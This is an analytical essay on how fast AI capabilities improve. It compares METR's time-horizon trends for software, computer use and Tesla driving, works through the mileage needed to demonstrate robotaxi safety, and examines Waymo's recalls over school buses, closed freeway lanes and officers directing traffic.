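METR describes computer use as about two years behind software. This is consistent with a 50-fold gap, which equals 5.6 doublings and takes 23 months at four months per doubling. Later results on computer use are roughly on that schedule. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which corresponds to a horizon of about 20 minutes if every task had the median length, compared with about two minutes in March 2025.

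The difference in doubling times greatly affects a two-year forecast. A skill that doubles every 20 months improves 2.3-fold in two years (2^1.2), while one that doubles every four months improves 64-fold (2^6). At these rates, a Tesla that went 100 miles between takeovers would go 230 miles two years later, and a coding model that could manage 100-minute tasks would manage 107-hour tasks.

### Why an hour of video is easier than an hour of driving

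METR found that a video's length barely predicted how hard questions about it were. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about clips under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would put the model's horizon above 1,000 minutes, which mostly shows that the measure doesn't suit the task.

To test whether long videos seem easy only because most of the footage is irrelevant, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Doubling the length of the relevant footage lowered accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points, though the data were also consistent with no effect. METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the length of the video.

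A driver, by contrast, has to get every moment right. A model that misses ten seconds of a cookery video can still identify the last spice added, but a car that misses the ten seconds in which a child crosses the road could hit the child. Good scores on hour-long videos therefore don't help much in forecasting how well a car will drive for an hour.

### How far to trust the driving trend

METR warns that each of its estimates is noisy. Some of the human times are rough. METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated the times for MATH by attempting 28 problems, 24 of which he got right. The computer-use estimate is especially uncertain because it relies on an overall score.

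The driving data have other weaknesses. Owners may make the system look more reliable than it is by turning it on only where they expect it to work, or less reliable by taking over out of impatience. If they try it in harder situations as the software improves, the data will understate its progress. The data also cover only Tesla. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures METR would need.

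Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress outside driving. METR notes that benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, so developers can easily use reinforcement learning to improve on them. The driving figures come from real roads, so part of the gap between 20 months and four may come from comparing real work with tests.

METR has since updated its software estimates. In May 2026, it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are too short. A 100-minute horizon in March 2025 that doubled every four months would have reached 19 hours by then, so METR's tasks became too short at about the time the trend predicted. The page repeats the finding that different fields show similar exponential trends from different starting points, but it includes no new driving estimate.

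It also explains why METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. METR expects that the trend at high reliability would resemble the trend at 50%. It would be useful to know whether the same is true of driving, where a 50% success rate is far too low.

### Each further step towards reliability

In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, the Berkeley computer scientist Jitendra Malik gave a reason to expect progress to slow as a vision problem nears a solution. On many vision problems, he said, a researcher can get 50% of the way to a solution in a minute and 90% in a day. Reaching 99% may take five years, and 99.99% may take longer than a lifetime. He called extrapolating from the early gains the "fallacy of the successful first step".

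Malik thinks people make this mistake about vision because recognising a friend across the street takes no conscious effort, whereas a proof feels hard. He said the last steps matter less for uses that tolerate errors, such as image search. He was pessimistic about fully autonomous driving in the near future because he thought that about 0.01% of cases would require sophisticated reasoning.

We can test part of this argument with METR's driving trend. A hypothetical car completes half of its one-hour drives without a takeover, and its failure rate keeps halving at a steady pace.

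| One-hour drives without a takeover | Halvings needed | Time at 20 months each | Time at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 90% | 2.7 | 4.5 years | 11 months |
| From 90% to 99% | 3.4 | 5.7 years | 14 months |
| From 99% to 99.99% | 6.7 | 11.1 years | 27 months |

As Malik argued, each step takes longer than the one before, even at a constant rate of improvement. But the steps lengthen far more slowly than in his example, where the second takes over a thousand times as long as the first. His numbers were illustrative and are unsuitable for dating a forecast. The doubling time matters more than the number of nines, because all the steps together take 21 years at Tesla's rate and a little over four at the rate of software.

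Malik's general rule has held up better than his own example of an easy case. He called freeway driving quite solvable and mentioned demonstrations going back to the 1980s. Fridman objected that even highways are an open problem once no person is available to take over, since the rare cases remain. In November 2026, about forty years after those demonstrations, Waymo took its cars off every US freeway because of closed lanes.

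Malik's pessimism about full autonomy is harder to judge. Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver by 2020, though only in one favourable suburb. Its Californian cars now stop for remote assistance about four times per 100 rides, so at least 96% of rides have no such stop. Waymo is still between Malik's second and third steps if needing help counts as a failure, but it is well past the last step if only a serious crash counts.

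### How many miles it takes to prove safety

One likely reason driving improves slowly is that failures become rarer as the car gets better, so engineers need more miles of driving to find each new one to study. If a car fails every 100 miles, a million miles of driving produces 10,000 failures. If it fails every 100,000 miles, the same driving produces only ten, and they may have ten different causes.

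The same scarcity makes safety hard to prove. Suppose a car has a probability r of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n deaths per mile. If American drivers average 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, showing that a self-driving car does better takes 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

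A car that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of having none. A car with a tenth of the human death rate would pass 74% of the time.

Waymo has probably driven far enough for the test to be informative. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was driving about two million miles a week that October. If the weekly distance then rose steadily to the 3.9 million miles of spring 2026 and stayed there, the total would have been about 325 million miles by December 2026.

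But the bound applies only to a record with no deaths, and someone has to decide which deaths count. A robotaxi waiting at a red light can be part of a fatal crash that a speeding driver caused. The calculation also assumes that the car and the roads stay the same, whereas Waymo keeps changing its software and opening in new cities. A software version used for ten weeks at 3.9 million miles a week would cover 39 million miles. If it had no deaths over that distance, its death rate could still be seven times the human one, judging by those miles alone.

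Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, objects to adding up all of Waymo's miles. He points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo drove most of its first 100 million miles on other versions of its software. The objection is fair, although treating every version as an entirely new driver would be too strict, since most of the code and the sensors carry over.

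### What Waymo's crash figures cover

Crashes that injure people are far more common than fatal ones, so their rates show sooner whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers over 100 million driverless miles, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). By autumn 2026, the company was reporting 95% fewer serious crashes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

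Percentages like these can come from small counts. If human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had two, the reduction is 90%. But two crashes could occur by chance when the true average is anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.2. The true reduction would then be between 64% and 99%, and even 64% would be a large improvement on human driving.

The comparison also depends on where people and robotaxis drive. Waymo chooses its streets and can stay off the road in bad weather, so a fair benchmark has to use human drivers on similar roads in similar conditions. Results from city streets don't apply to a snowy town or a freeway at night.

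Crash statistics also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't lead to a crash. A car that drives past a school bus while children are getting off is counted only if it hits someone. Waymo can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still handle one kind of situation badly, as it did with school buses.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of such a bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the bus's other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. The agency had one incident on file, but thought earlier ones were likely because the fleet drove so many miles.

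Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long included a feature to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove it on to clear the path.

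So the car detected the bus and treated it as important. Two features that each made sense, giving way to buses and predicting where they would go, combined to produce an illegal and dangerous action. Testing whether the car could recognise a school bus would not have revealed this problem.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company installed new software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after the cars already had the fix. A recall of this kind is a formal report to the regulator.

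Austin's school district told Waymo on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since 5 November, although some of those cars may not have received the update yet. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when children travel, but Waymo refused. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

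One of them, described in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

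The software fix could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and the remote worker made the mistake. Remote help is supposed to cover situations that software can't handle, but the worker sees the scene through a camera and may have only seconds to judge it.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the fix was adequate. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the new software. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the regulator kept the total confidential and that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

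The fix may have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before an update and 30 in the twelve months after it, 60% came after the update, but the monthly rate fell from 10 to 2.5. Judging the real fix would require knowing how many times Waymos met a stopped bus before and after it. Waymo told reporters it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation usually requires a camera on the bus.

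### Better than the average driver, or better in each situation?

Waymo answered the criticism in Austin by citing its overall record, including 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Koopman thinks that a robotaxi should behave at least as safely as a careful human driver in each situation, and that a good average doesn't excuse a failure a competent person would easily avoid. He wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from buses that were loading passengers until it could prove it had fixed the problem.

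His standard is stricter than the one most people apply to public health, where a measure that prevents many deaths can be justified even if it causes some new harms. If Waymo's crash figures are right, taking its cars off the road for eight hours a day would put some passengers back into cars with more dangerous drivers. But Koopman notes that school districts publish their bus stops and times, so Waymo could have routed its cars around them instead.

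Koopman also compares violation rates. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so 24 violations is 12 for every 100 cars, and he puts the figure for human drivers at roughly 1%. But a taxi spends much more of the day on the road. If a robotaxi drives five times as far as a private car, the difference per mile is about 2.4-fold. Koopman's figure for repeat tickets is more informative. About 98% of people ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket. A person learns from one ticket, but every Waymo runs the same software, so the whole fleet repeats a mistake until the engineers correct it.

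Once Waymo has a fix that works, every car also gets it within days, much faster than a driving school could teach the same lesson to all of a city's teenagers. This includes cars that have never encountered a school bus.

### Closed lanes and hand signals

Something similar happened with freeway construction zones. In April and May 2026, Waymos failed to recognise work zones 13 times in Phoenix and San Francisco, according to TTNews' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Six of the cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp-closure signs. According to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into*, the cars either did not recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

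Waymo began installing a fix on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, with California following later. Rivers reports from the recall documents that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury.

Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. California then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, though the remedy was still unfinished.

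These events are very rare for any one car. If the fleet drove 3.9 million miles a week, eleven incidents in 40 days is one every two million miles, or about 170 years of driving at 12,000 miles a year. The rate per mile on freeways was higher, because most of the fleet's miles are on city streets. The fleet as a whole, though, runs into such a case about twice a week, sometimes in a lane where road workers are standing.

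Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. In one case, a Waymo obeyed an officer's signals until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

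A human driver would remember that an officer was there a moment ago. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, sees this as part of the wider problem that people on the road constantly improvise rules. Hogan had never heard of a rolling roadblock before encountering one in California, but stayed behind the police car because it seemed obvious that the officer wanted that.

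| Situation | What went wrong | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | The car saw the bus but decided that it was in the way | Software updated in November 2025; NHTSA is reviewing whether that was enough |
| Stopped school bus, 12 January 2026 | The car asked for help and got a wrong answer | NTSB investigation open |
| Flooded lane on a fast road | The car could detect the water and slow down without stopping | Interim remedy in May 2026 |
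| Closed freeway lane | The car missed the work zone or gave priority to another hazard | Updated in June 2026, failed again, no final remedy |
| Officer directing traffic | The car lost sight of the officer | Updated in November 2026 |

The flooding entry comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In most of these cases the car noticed the important object but failed to work out what it meant, what would happen next or which of two dangers mattered more. Malik counts this kind of prediction as part of perception, but a forecaster who predicts progress in driving from object-recognition scores leaves it out.

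### Would a vision-language model have stopped for the bus?

Malik argued that people can handle driving situations they have never practised because they already know a lot about the world before they learn to drive. A teenager starting lessons knows how objects look from different sides, how people move and how things fall, so the lessons mainly add control of the car and a sense of typical traffic. This earlier knowledge helps a driver avoid junk falling from a truck without ever having practised it. Malik saw no reason in principle why neural networks couldn't acquire such knowledge, but thought learning methods would have to change significantly.

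A vision-language model is one way to give a car some of that background. Its training includes pictures and descriptions of school buses, roadworks and police officers, so it doesn't have to learn about them from driving alone. Such models answer the kind of question that the Waymo sent to Michigan.

The model would have to be very reliable, though. Suppose a fleet queries it 100 times on each of 180 school days, and 99% of its answers are right. That leaves 180 wrong answers a year. Even if only half of them were a mistaken "no", the cars would pass 90 loading buses, far more than the 24 violations that caused the dispute in Austin.

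The car can err toward waiting, because a false alarm only delays it, while missing a bus's active signals sends it past children. If missing them is 1,000 times as bad, the car should go only when the probability of active signals is below about 0.1%. That rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate at such low values, and checking that takes thousands of examples of buses with and without active signals.

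Better recognition also would not have fixed the original fault. The software had detected the bus but drove on because of a wrong prediction. A language model that could reason about the scene might have inferred that a bus with children at its door isn't about to move. But it would have had to do so quickly enough, and the rest of the software would have had to prioritize that inference over the rule against blocking buses.

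Companies can also collect rare scenes deliberately. Waymo and the Austin district gathered data on the light patterns of school buses, and in early December 2025 the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

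A parking lot can provide different buses and lights, but not most of what surrounds them on a road, such as a junction at an odd angle or impatient drivers overtaking on the left. Similarly, vision-language models trained on artificial pictures of gauges improved much more on artificial pictures than on real photographs.

Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning is part of the problem. In this approach, one large network learns to go from sensor data to driving decisions, replacing separate programs for seeing, predicting and planning. He had predicted that such systems would drive better in ordinary conditions but be harder to correct in rare ones, because engineers can't simply add a rule for school buses. He speculates that Waymo made a change of this kind before the violations began.

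The recall report only weakly supports that suspicion. It attributes the problem to a new prediction method, which could be a learned network or something simpler. Waymo's fix changed a priority in the software, much as an engineer would correct a rule. The number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, counted for each software release, would show whether the corrections lasted, but Waymo has not published those numbers.
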